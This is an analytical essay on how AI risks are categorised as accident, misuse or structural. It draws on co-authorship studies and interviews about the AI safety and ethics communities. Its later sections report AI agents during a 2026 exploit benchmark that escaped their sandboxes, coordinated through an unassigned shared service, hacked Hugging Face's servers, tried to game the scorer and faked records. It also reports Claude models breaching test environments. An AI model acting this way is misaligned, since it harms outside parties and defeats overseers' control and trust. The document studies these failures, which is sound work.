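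A catastrophic-risk researcher would probably not consider 240 wrongful decisions a catastrophe, but would ask what happens if every agency does the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that officials' discretion helps keep a state responsive to its people. For example, a caseworker can make an exception for a family in trouble or object to a cruel rule. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes how organisations can come to trust AI advice too much, check it less and miss its errors, which encourages them to rely on it even more. The catastrophic-risk researcher might want the agency to keep enough trained staff to run the office without the software.

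The structural risk and AI ethics diagnoses overlap, since the agency had a financial reason to automate and the people harmed by its mistakes had no say. The table shows where the remedies would help.

| Remedy | Effect on present injustice | Effect on long-term loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who can overrule the software | Reduces it, if they use the power fairly | Reduces it |
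| Outside audits with published results | Reduces it, if the agency acts on them | Reduces it somewhat |
| Back payments to wronged claimants | Reduces it | Very little |
| Lower, equal error rates | Reduces it | May increase it |
| A cap on the share of decisions made by software | Depends on whether officials are fairer than the software | Reduces it |

The two researchers are most likely to disagree about the fourth row. Suppose the supplier cuts the software's error rate to 0.5% for both groups, so its errors affect 50 people instead of 240. That would resolve much of the ethics researcher's complaint, though some ethics researchers would still object to surveillance of the poor. The other researcher may worry more, because better software gives the agency a stronger reason to dismiss its caseworkers.

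If prejudiced officials refused minority claims by hand, that would be a serious injustice but would hardly count as disempowerment by AI. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whether present institutions are just. A claimant who never had any influence over the agency has good reason to think that question comes first.

### The distraction objection

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial recognition, is one of the most prominent critics of the catastrophic-risk agenda. She and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the focus on future existential threats obscures harm AI systems already do. In a 2023 editorial, Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

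Some people on the other side have also insisted on the difference. According to Kasirzadeh, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. It acknowledges that resources are limited but argues that joint work would use them more efficiently. This answers anyone who thinks catastrophic risk deserves no attention. It is a weaker answer to Suresh Venkatasubramanian's point that Congress attends to technology only briefly. With so little time available, a hearing on extinction may replace one on benefits software.

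Structural accounts offer a better reply because they make work on present harms part of preventing catastrophe. Critch and Russell call racism and other injustice risk factors for humanity's survival. But on this view, some injustices matter more than others for reasons unrelated to the victims. If 240 wrongful decisions don't weaken society enough to contribute to a collapse, the argument gives no reason to correct them. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk has existential implications.

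Shared vocabulary can also conceal unequal power. In AI ethics, "power" may mean an employer's power over applicants, while in work on disempowerment it often means humanity's power in relation to AI. Treating humanity as one party leaves out which people hold power now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in either community can invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. The better-funded side can do this more easily because it can decide which joint projects go ahead.

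Defenders of bridging can reply that it doesn't require the two communities to merge. Stix and Maas value diversity among researchers and expect some projects to matter to only one group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on shared problems and warn that forcing communities or worldviews together could dilute both. This reply seems fair as long as ethics researchers can refuse a joint project without losing their funding.

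### Whether a broader subject weakens work on misalignment

The opposite worry is that seeking common ground would take too much time and attention from catastrophic-risk research. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that some long-term researchers think their problems matter far more than any near-term concern. A powerful misaligned system could kill everyone whether or not their society was fair, so time spent on benefits software is time taken from preventing that outcome. A broad agenda is also hard to turn into experiments, and some technical strategies, such as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set structural risks aside.

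Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's survey gives this worry some support. They classed only 59 papers as "critical bridging", meaning that the papers engage with the other field and combine its concerns with their own. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attack, compared with about 20% of papers that didn't engage with the other field. But 25% of the bridging papers dealt with reward modelling, a method for teaching AI systems what people want, compared with 10% of the unengaged papers. Bridging papers therefore seem to draw on one part of alignment research and leave out another, though these figures don't show that anyone abandoned technical work to do bridging work.

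The counts are fairly rough because a language model scored the papers. The researchers also rated a sample themselves, and at first their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings, so the final agreement figure is not a fully independent check.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, because the designers and their employers would still face pressure to replace people. Kasirzadeh adds that methods can move between the fields. For example, techniques for explaining individual automated decisions preceded some current work on how advanced models work internally.

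These are good reasons for the field as a whole to study structural risk, but they don't show that someone skilled at detecting deception in AI models should switch to welfare policy. Large funders and government institutes have a stronger reason to be broad, because they can support both kinds of work and what they leave out affects what everyone else studies.

### Joint institutions and laws since 2025

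Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the recent launch of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a sign that the AI safety and AI ethics communities have begun to bridge their divide. The association has both groups' concerns in its name but can still hold separate sessions for each. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence" and note that it helps diverse groups form coalitions but leaves gaps between their subjects. Their survey ends in July 2025, so it can't show whether the association has changed what its members write.

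The European Union's AI Act has a similar division. It classes software that decides who can receive essential public benefits as high-risk, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which began to apply in August 2025. Both researchers in the benefits example could support the law for their own reasons, much as Stix and Maas proposed. But a benefits agency could follow the rules for its software while it and hundreds of other agencies gradually lost the staff who could do the work without the software.

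## Co-authorship data and interviews on divided research communities

The EU's AI Act assigns legal duties by type of risk. AI companies and expert panels also sort risks before deciding what to study, and how they sort them can affect whose expertise they need.

### How two documents allocate the work

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, groups risks by the kind of remedy they need.

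| Area | Source of the harm | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user who means harm | Main subject |
| Misalignment | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Main subject |
| Mistakes | An AI system that doesn't know its actions will do harm | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | Interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems | Out of scope |

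An AI agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. DeepMind's researchers argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI. They suggest improving the AI, keeping it away from decisions with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and releasing it in stages.

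They leave out structural risks partly because a single developer can do little about them. By definition, these are harms that correcting one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented, so the remedy is often a new norm or institution.

The three-part division counts both misalignment and mistakes as accidents. Of these, the plan covers misalignment, which machine-learning researchers study, and leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. This is reasonable if AI companies practise safety engineering, but interviews by Rismani and colleagues in 2022 suggested that several large technology companies had little experience of it. Safety engineers and social scientists would also have most to offer in the two areas the plan leaves out.

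Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the term "structural risk", co-wrote the plan, so the team knew what it was leaving out. A company can also work on a subject that its technical plan omits, so the plan is better evidence of how DeepMind's safety researchers divided up their own problem than of what the whole company does.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both everyday errors and loss of control. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

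The chapter on risks gives 26 pages to malicious use, 13 to malfunctions and 12 to systemic risks. The systemic part covers only labour markets and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The previous year's edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues explain that after consultation they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and a careful review is most useful. They wanted to complement other assessments of AI's broader effects, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

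This classification has no separate section on arms races or nuclear deterrence, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to explain structural risk. It lists the pressure on developers to put speed before caution as an obstacle to managing risks. The third category therefore covers more of what economists and psychologists study than of what scholars of war study.

The report separates risks into chapters by category, but its contributors came from several fields. The writers include Rismani, who tried hazard analysis on AI systems, and Kasirzadeh, who argued that social harms can accumulate into a catastrophe. Carina Prunkl, who had proposed replacing the labels "near-term" and "long-term", was one of the two lead writers, and the economist Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser. The list of contributors doesn't show how closely they worked together.

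The same data can also be relevant to several categories. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the British AI Security Institute, uses the same four labels as DeepMind to discuss 177,436 software tools for AI agents. A payment tool could help a thief, let an agent send money by mistake, or contribute to a bank run if many agents withdrew money at once. Stein calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical", but a regulator who counts payment tools to watch for fraud could use the same count to watch for bank runs.

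### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship gives more direct evidence of who works together. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compares people who write about AI safety with people who write about AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

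Each paper received a score:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller classed papers that scored exactly 1 as "pure safety", those that scored exactly 0 as "pure ethics", and the rest as "mixed". They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

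They found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning about five in six links joined people in the same group. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, about half the links would be between members of the same group. On this measure, the two fields look quite separate.

But 51% of the authors in this network were mixed, partly because of the strict scoring rule. Suppose each paper by a safety researcher has an independent 10% chance of including an ethics keyword. A researcher with two papers then has a 19% chance of counting as mixed, and one with ten papers has a 65% chance. Someone labeled mixed may therefore work in both fields, or may only have published a lot.

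Mixed authors also create a problem for the 83.1% figure, which Roytburg and Miller describe as collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field. Under their scoring rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. If the joint paper contained any safety keywords, the ethics author would no longer be pure, and if it contained only ethics keywords, the safety author would no longer be pure. Without the mixed authors, homophily would therefore have been 100%.

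The calculation must have treated at least some mixed authors as belonging to one field, though the paper doesn't explain how. The separate figures for each field support this, because they fit a network with only two groups. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields, so 491 of every 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within a field.

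The labels also make co-authors look more alike than they are, because a joint paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it. In a simple example, everybody writes three papers, chance decides each paper's subject and authors, and people belong to whichever field most of their papers are in. Two people who write a safety paper together then each have a 75% chance of being in the safety group, so they share a group 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers their own field. The reported 83.1% is well above that, so the divide is probably real, but comparing 83.1% with 50% exaggerates its size.

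### Steps between researchers

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two people. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who have never written together but share a co-author are two steps apart. The table shows the share of pairs that are connected.

| Within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
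| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With the labels shuffled at random among the same authors, they expected 21.5% of safety-ethics pairs to be within five co-authorship steps of each other. The actual figure was 16.9%, which they took as evidence of a barrier between the fields. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be that close, so part of the gap may reflect scattered groups within AI ethics rather than distance between ethics and safety. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

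The two fields also connect largely through a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist whatever the authors worked on, because a few people write with many others and paths of every kind tend to run through them.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the connections are fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, but it did so in the randomised networks too. Removing 400 authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which is better evidence that prolific authors help link the fields.

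### Why the data don't test the three framings

The study compares safety with ethics, so it can't show whether people who work on accidents, misuse and structural risk are separate from one another. Its keywords "reward hacking", "AI misuse" and "AI arms race" correspond to the three framings, but all count as safety. Structural risk is also split between the two groups, because "economic displacement" and "power asymmetry" are ethics keywords. The study would therefore place an economist who writes about job losses in ethics and a game theorist who writes about AI arms races in safety, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have counted both as experts on structural risk.

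Many relevant experts would not appear in the data. Economists, biosecurity specialists and international relations scholars mostly publish outside these twelve conferences, and the language model was told to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity. About a fifth of the remaining papers came from two AI ethics conferences, while the study left out preprints, which safety researchers use heavily.

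To find out which experts each framing brought in, researchers would have to label each paper's framing as accident, misuse or structural, record the field each author trained in, and include journals from those fields. Neither the co-authorship study nor the survey and interviews described below did this.

### How often papers address the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's survey of papers measures contact by what researchers write about rather than by co-authorship. It includes safety preprints and builds on their earlier review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research. A language model scored the papers and classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Of the rest, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 bridged the two fields, and 32 attacked the other side.

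The word "disengagement" overstates what the ratings measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest engagement rating if it never mentions the other field. A paper on a faster way to detect reward hacking may leave out hiring discrimination only because the topic isn't relevant.

Fewer than 1% of the papers were openly hostile, so the public quarrel between the two camps is a poor guide to what most of their members write. Attacks were relatively more common in ethics papers, while safety papers were more likely to acknowledge the other field or combine its concerns with their own. People may be more hostile on social media or when reviewing grants, which a survey of papers can't detect.

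### Interviews with researchers

Papers also can't show who wanted to collaborate and failed. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. They wanted to know why so few researchers in these fields do human research, the paper's term for collecting data from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork.

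The survey divided respondents into 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative researchers. Sociotechnical researchers study AI together with the people and institutions that use it, and normative researchers study what ought to be done. Most groups wanted to do more human research than they did. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least often, though 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area.

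Respondents also rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks. For a serious current problem, the statistical model estimates that sociotechnical researchers rated human research 0.74 points above other methods, while technical researchers rated it 0.42 points above. For a serious future problem, such as human extinction, the estimates fall to 0.41 and 0.09. Technical researchers evidently saw an advantage in human research for current problems, but little for problems that nobody has experienced yet.

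The table gives average ratings for how much some barriers had affected respondents' own human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

Studying how people interact with AI can cost far more than computational research. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000.

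Interviewees also described pressures that do not appear in the averages. Some supervisors opposed research with human subjects, and one student planned to fit it into a doctorate that still looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". One researcher found it hard to meet experts in human-centred AI, and another, describing a conference meant to unite the fields, said "the safety groups have money and presence".

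Bo and colleagues had all done human research themselves, and they recruited mainly through that conference, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. People who attend it are probably more interested in working across fields than most, so the figure of 77 out of 93 is likely too high for the field as a whole. Industry researchers were underrepresented, and the interviewees had volunteered, so many were probably already sympathetic to human research. The interviews are good evidence that these barriers exist, but not of how common they are.

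Shared beliefs may also separate the groups. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed and colleagues' *Building the epistemic community of AI safety* (2023) among works that criticise the field's ties to effective altruism and related movements for making safety researchers think alike and excluding outsiders. If that is right, some of the separation comes from whom the community accepts, and a count of joint papers can't distinguish that from a difference in skills.

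### The case for specialisation

Separate groups may be good at different things. Testing AI models for deception requires programming and statistics, while studying how benefits claimants experience automated decisions requires skill at interviewing. Technical researchers in the survey rated uncertainty about human research methods at 1.9 as a barrier, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. Some technical researchers could learn these methods, but it may be quicker for people who already know them to do the work.

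Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research also needs its own standards of evidence. In much of AI research, a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time is excellent, but a safety researcher has to worry that the remaining 0.1% includes a catastrophe. Navaie compares safety research with mainstream AI research rather than AI ethics, so the argument supports a specialised field of safety but doesn't show that this field should stay separate from ethics.

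Separate groups can also pursue different ideas. A researcher who suspects that everyone else has misunderstood a problem may work better outside the main group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that staying out of the dispute may help protect researchers' funding from political polarisation.

One drawback of this arrangement is duplicated work. Ethics researchers study transparency so that people affected by a decision can understand it, while safety researchers study interpretability to find out what a model is doing internally. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability techniques could help with the audits that ethics researchers want. Ethics researchers would first have to hear of the techniques, though reading a paper may be enough. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, which doesn't capture ideas that spread through reading.

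A closed group also has fewer outsiders to check its claims. In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main result. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and one person did the coding, but the finding is worrying in a field where some failures would be irreversible. Navaie proposes remedies drawn from aviation, medicine and nuclear safety, so even a specialised field can benefit from outside expertise.

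On balance, specialisation explains the separation better than a refusal to talk. Open hostility is rare in the papers, respondents rated time and money as bigger barriers than a lack of collaborators, and their preferred methods varied with the problem. Supervisors and funders probably widen the gap, though. A division of labour is harder to defend when students who want to work across it have to disguise what they are doing, or when one side has most of the money.

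Dividing the work among research groups also depends on somebody taking up what each group leaves out. DeepMind's researchers have a good reason not to design international institutions, since few of them were hired for that. But if a company decides without safety engineers present that ordinary engineering will take care of mistakes, the people deciding may not know how much work that involves.

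## Incidents that fit more than one category

A single incident can concern several of these research groups. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so it fits the definition of an accident. But the agents attacked the company much as criminal hackers would, and some press coverage has linked the case to commercial pressure on AI companies.

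### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. As in other capture-the-flag exercises, an agent passes a task by retrieving a flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to find the limits of what its models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

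Stuck agents discovered they could leave one another messages in a service their sandboxes shared for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

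Most of the discussion was about tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

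### What the agents were trying to do

*Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that investigators agree on whose agents were responsible but not entirely on why they did it. Hugging Face's investigators inferred that an agent expected to find solutions to the test there. Fortune (2026) similarly reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Wijk and colleagues found a different main reason for the attack in the agents' messages and written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked and then trick it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags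 were obtained, so the attack did not help them.

OpenAI accepts much of this account but also calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Both can be true, because different agents gave different reasons. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions to specific tasks among the less common reasons.

The difference matters for prevention. Keeping solutions off the internet might stop an agent from copying them, but it wouldn't stop an agent that already has the flag from hiding how it got it.

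The evidence on motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than they could read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyze them, though they describe these models as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done about 5% of the activity under investigation. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the rest. But some of the reasoning is hard to misread. Several agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical and then joined in, while a few refused.

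### Containment and the warnings before July

The agents' behaviour would count as reward hacking, one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that training sometimes rewarded this probing.

The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors noted that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Fortune, as cited in Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and cheating has a 5% chance of going unnoticed. On an impossible task, cheating then scores 0.05 on average, while admitting defeat scores 0. If the scorer deducted 0.1 from agents it caught,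 cheating would average 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045, which is worse than admitting defeat.

A safety engineer using STPA would also look at the people who could have stopped the test. OpenAI's two accounts include several missed opportunities:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet during training. The leaders who later handled the problem didn't learn how significant this was.
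- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents working on ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day.

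OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests, just as Uber had a safeguard that it wasn't using when its car crashed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But this is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

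### An attack without a human attacker

It made little difference to Hugging Face whether the intruder was a person. The agents searched for weak points, divided up the work and shared what they found. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the ones they noticed were small tests.

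OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later came to see it as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The change affects which remedies look useful. Many protections against misuse, such as vetting customers, closing accounts and threatening prosecution, assume that a person wants to do harm. In this case the user was OpenAI itself, which had asked the agents to attack software, but not Hugging Face's.

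Protections that work against any intruder are more relevant. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested whether agents that couldn't finish their work would coordinate through a channel nobody had assigned to them. It recommends keeping shared services out of sandboxes, because a rule against using them failed. The offline test could not recreate the escape itself.

Under DeepMind's classification, the agents that knowingly went beyond their task would count as misaligned, but the harm from their cooperation would count as structural, a category DeepMind's technical plan leaves out.

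### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had committed three breaches during its own security tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their standard safeguards, as OpenAI had. The models reached the public internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test sessions.

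The human mistake was therefore simpler than at OpenAI, where the agents had to find an unknown flaw to get out. A setup check might have caught Anthropic's problem, but at OpenAI it could have confirmed that the sandbox worked as designed and still missed the flaw. Both companies were measuring an ability to attack, so a containment failure was likely to have serious consequences. The number of sessions also matters, because a company that runs 141,000 sessions should expect about three breaches from a fault that causes only one in every 50,000.

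### Whether competition shaped the precautions

There is much less evidence for the structural reading. The evidence would be strong if, for example, an OpenAI manager had written that the test must continue because a rival was about to release a better model, but nothing that specific is public.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its sandbox controls "balanced security and utility", because some work needed access to software or web pages. A company with no competitors would face the same trade-off. After the incident, OpenAI reported that tightening its controls had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Precautions evidently take time, which gives a company in a race some reason to skimp on them, but this doesn't show that OpenAI did so for that reason. Financiarul describes safety checks as competing with launch deadlines across the industry, but this is a general,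 second-hand observation.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Similar incidents at several companies might result from competitive pressure, but they could also result from the similar ways these companies train their models. OpenAI later put its largest planned training run on hold, which is evidence that competition still leaves a company a choice, though it did so after a public embarrassment.

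California's lawsuit against OpenAI is also weak evidence of a race. It relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, but that law covers unlawful and deceptive business practices in general. The state alleges that OpenAI had inadequate safeguards and misled the public, and it could prove both without showing that any rival influenced OpenAI.

### Who investigated

Security specialists and AI safety researchers did most of the investigating. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and outside lawyers, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its own servers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. None of the outside experts OpenAI names is an accident investigator, an economist or a researcher who studies organisations.

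OpenAI's technical report has a chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, but no comparable chapter on why staff let the June run continue or why the warning in May didn't reach the right people. OpenAI says it is reviewing those processes itself. It has changed some of them. For instance, staff must now pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

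The outside researchers couldn't fill the gap, because their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions.

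The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Their admission is better evidence of a structural problem than anything public about the test itself, because it shows how incentives can affect an investigation even when everyone is honest. Some critics wanted an investigator with powers like those of the NTSB, which didn't need Uber's permission to ask about its managers.

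California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those incidents public, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. In one alleged case, on 20 September, OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested these claims. If the September allegation is true, better detection had not ensured that someone would stop the run promptly.

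### Negligence

Krueger's complaint that "accident" excuses people who ignored an obvious risk applies well to this case. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, he added that "misuse" suggests a villain, whereas most people are only somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Neither term clearly describes them. He had no great objection to either word on its own.

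Shah's reply that people do blame companies for accidents also holds up fairly well. OpenAI has been blamed even though it uses the similarly neutral word "incident". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs, and California sued.

Others in the discussion doubted that a harsher word would help. When someone suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger, who has long worked in AI safety, replied that researchers wouldn't feel reckless and would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep a category for harm that nobody intended, because newcomers tend to assume that an AI disaster must be deliberate. Both points are compatible with Krueger's, since we can say that nobody wanted the harm and still ask what the people in charge knew.

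A reply to the post Whittlestone co-wrote lists five legal degrees of responsibility, which make that second question more precise. The last column applies these degrees to the people who ran OpenAI's test.

| Degree | State of mind | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Someone wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow | Someone knew the agents would get out and ran the test anyway |
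| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Someone understood the warnings and accepted the risk |
| Negligence | Should have known | The warnings should have led to a halt, but nobody grasped what they meant |
| Accident | Couldn't have been expected to know | The warnings were too unclear for a careful person to act on |

OpenAI's account belongs near the bottom of the table, but its wording varies. The company comes close to admitting negligence in its blog post, where it says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but not in the technical report of the same day, where the phrase is "could have triggered".

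California's attorney general assigns OpenAI more blame. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company knew its models were dangerous and still chose to run them in a flawed environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. If he is right, "recklessness" may be a better word for the company's conduct.

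The legal scale works best for judging one person's state of mind. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, on-call staff assessed the alert in June, and leaders handled the outage in July. Each group may have acted reasonably on what it knew, but the company as a whole had enough information to stop.

### Structure as a cause of accidents and misuse

In their post on structural risk, Whittlestone and her co-author distinguish AI risks with structural causes from other risks that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. The first group overlaps with accidents and misuse. If researchers published a model to improve their reputations and someone else used it to spread misinformation, that would be misuse with a structural cause. The Hugging Face case would be an accident with a structural cause if competition had weakened OpenAI's precautions.

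The co-author who came to find the categories confusing also thought it unclear when a harm comes "mostly" from one cause. The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose agents escape from a test only if it contains an impossible task (a 40% chance), the sandbox has a flaw they can find (50%) and nobody is monitoring them (50%). If these chances are independent, the risk of an escape is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%. Removing any one condition reduces the risk to zero, so each is responsible for all of it, and their shares of the blame would add up to 300%.

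Suppose the company is in a hurry, and that without the hurry the chances of a flaw and of no monitoring would each be 25%. The risk would be 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.5%. Hurry accounts for three-quarters of the risk, although it isn't one of the three conditions and someone inspecting the sandbox wouldn't find it.

Kilian's account of structural risk allows for this kind of cause. He treats structure as a source of accidents and misuse, and also considers how AI changes society and how the two effects can reinforce each other. OpenAI's conclusions from the incident suggest a possible example. The company expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately and urges defenders to rely more on AI. If that increases demand for models that are good at hacking, companies will have to test more of them, giving agents more chances to escape.

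*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) takes a similar approach with a computer simulation that varies the pressure to score well, the agents' ability, their access to other systems and the weakness of the controls. The simulation can compare combinations of these causes under its own assumptions, but it doesn't estimate the probability of another real incident.

Explaining an incident by a combination of causes has risks. Competition can be used to explain everything, since every AI company has competitors, and it can serve as an excuse, which was Shah's worry about the word "structural". The approach works only if there is evidence for each proposed cause and someone who could have changed it. For the Hugging Face incident, there is good evidence for impossible tasks, a flawed sandbox, missing monitors and warnings that didn't lead to a halt. The evidence for competition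 is poor, so its role should remain an open question until someone obtains records of why OpenAI made its decisions.

### Harms with no clear owner

The three categories still help funders describe a programme and newcomers learn what people worry about. They are less useful for deciding who should deal with a particular harm, and some harms can easily end up being dealt with by nobody.

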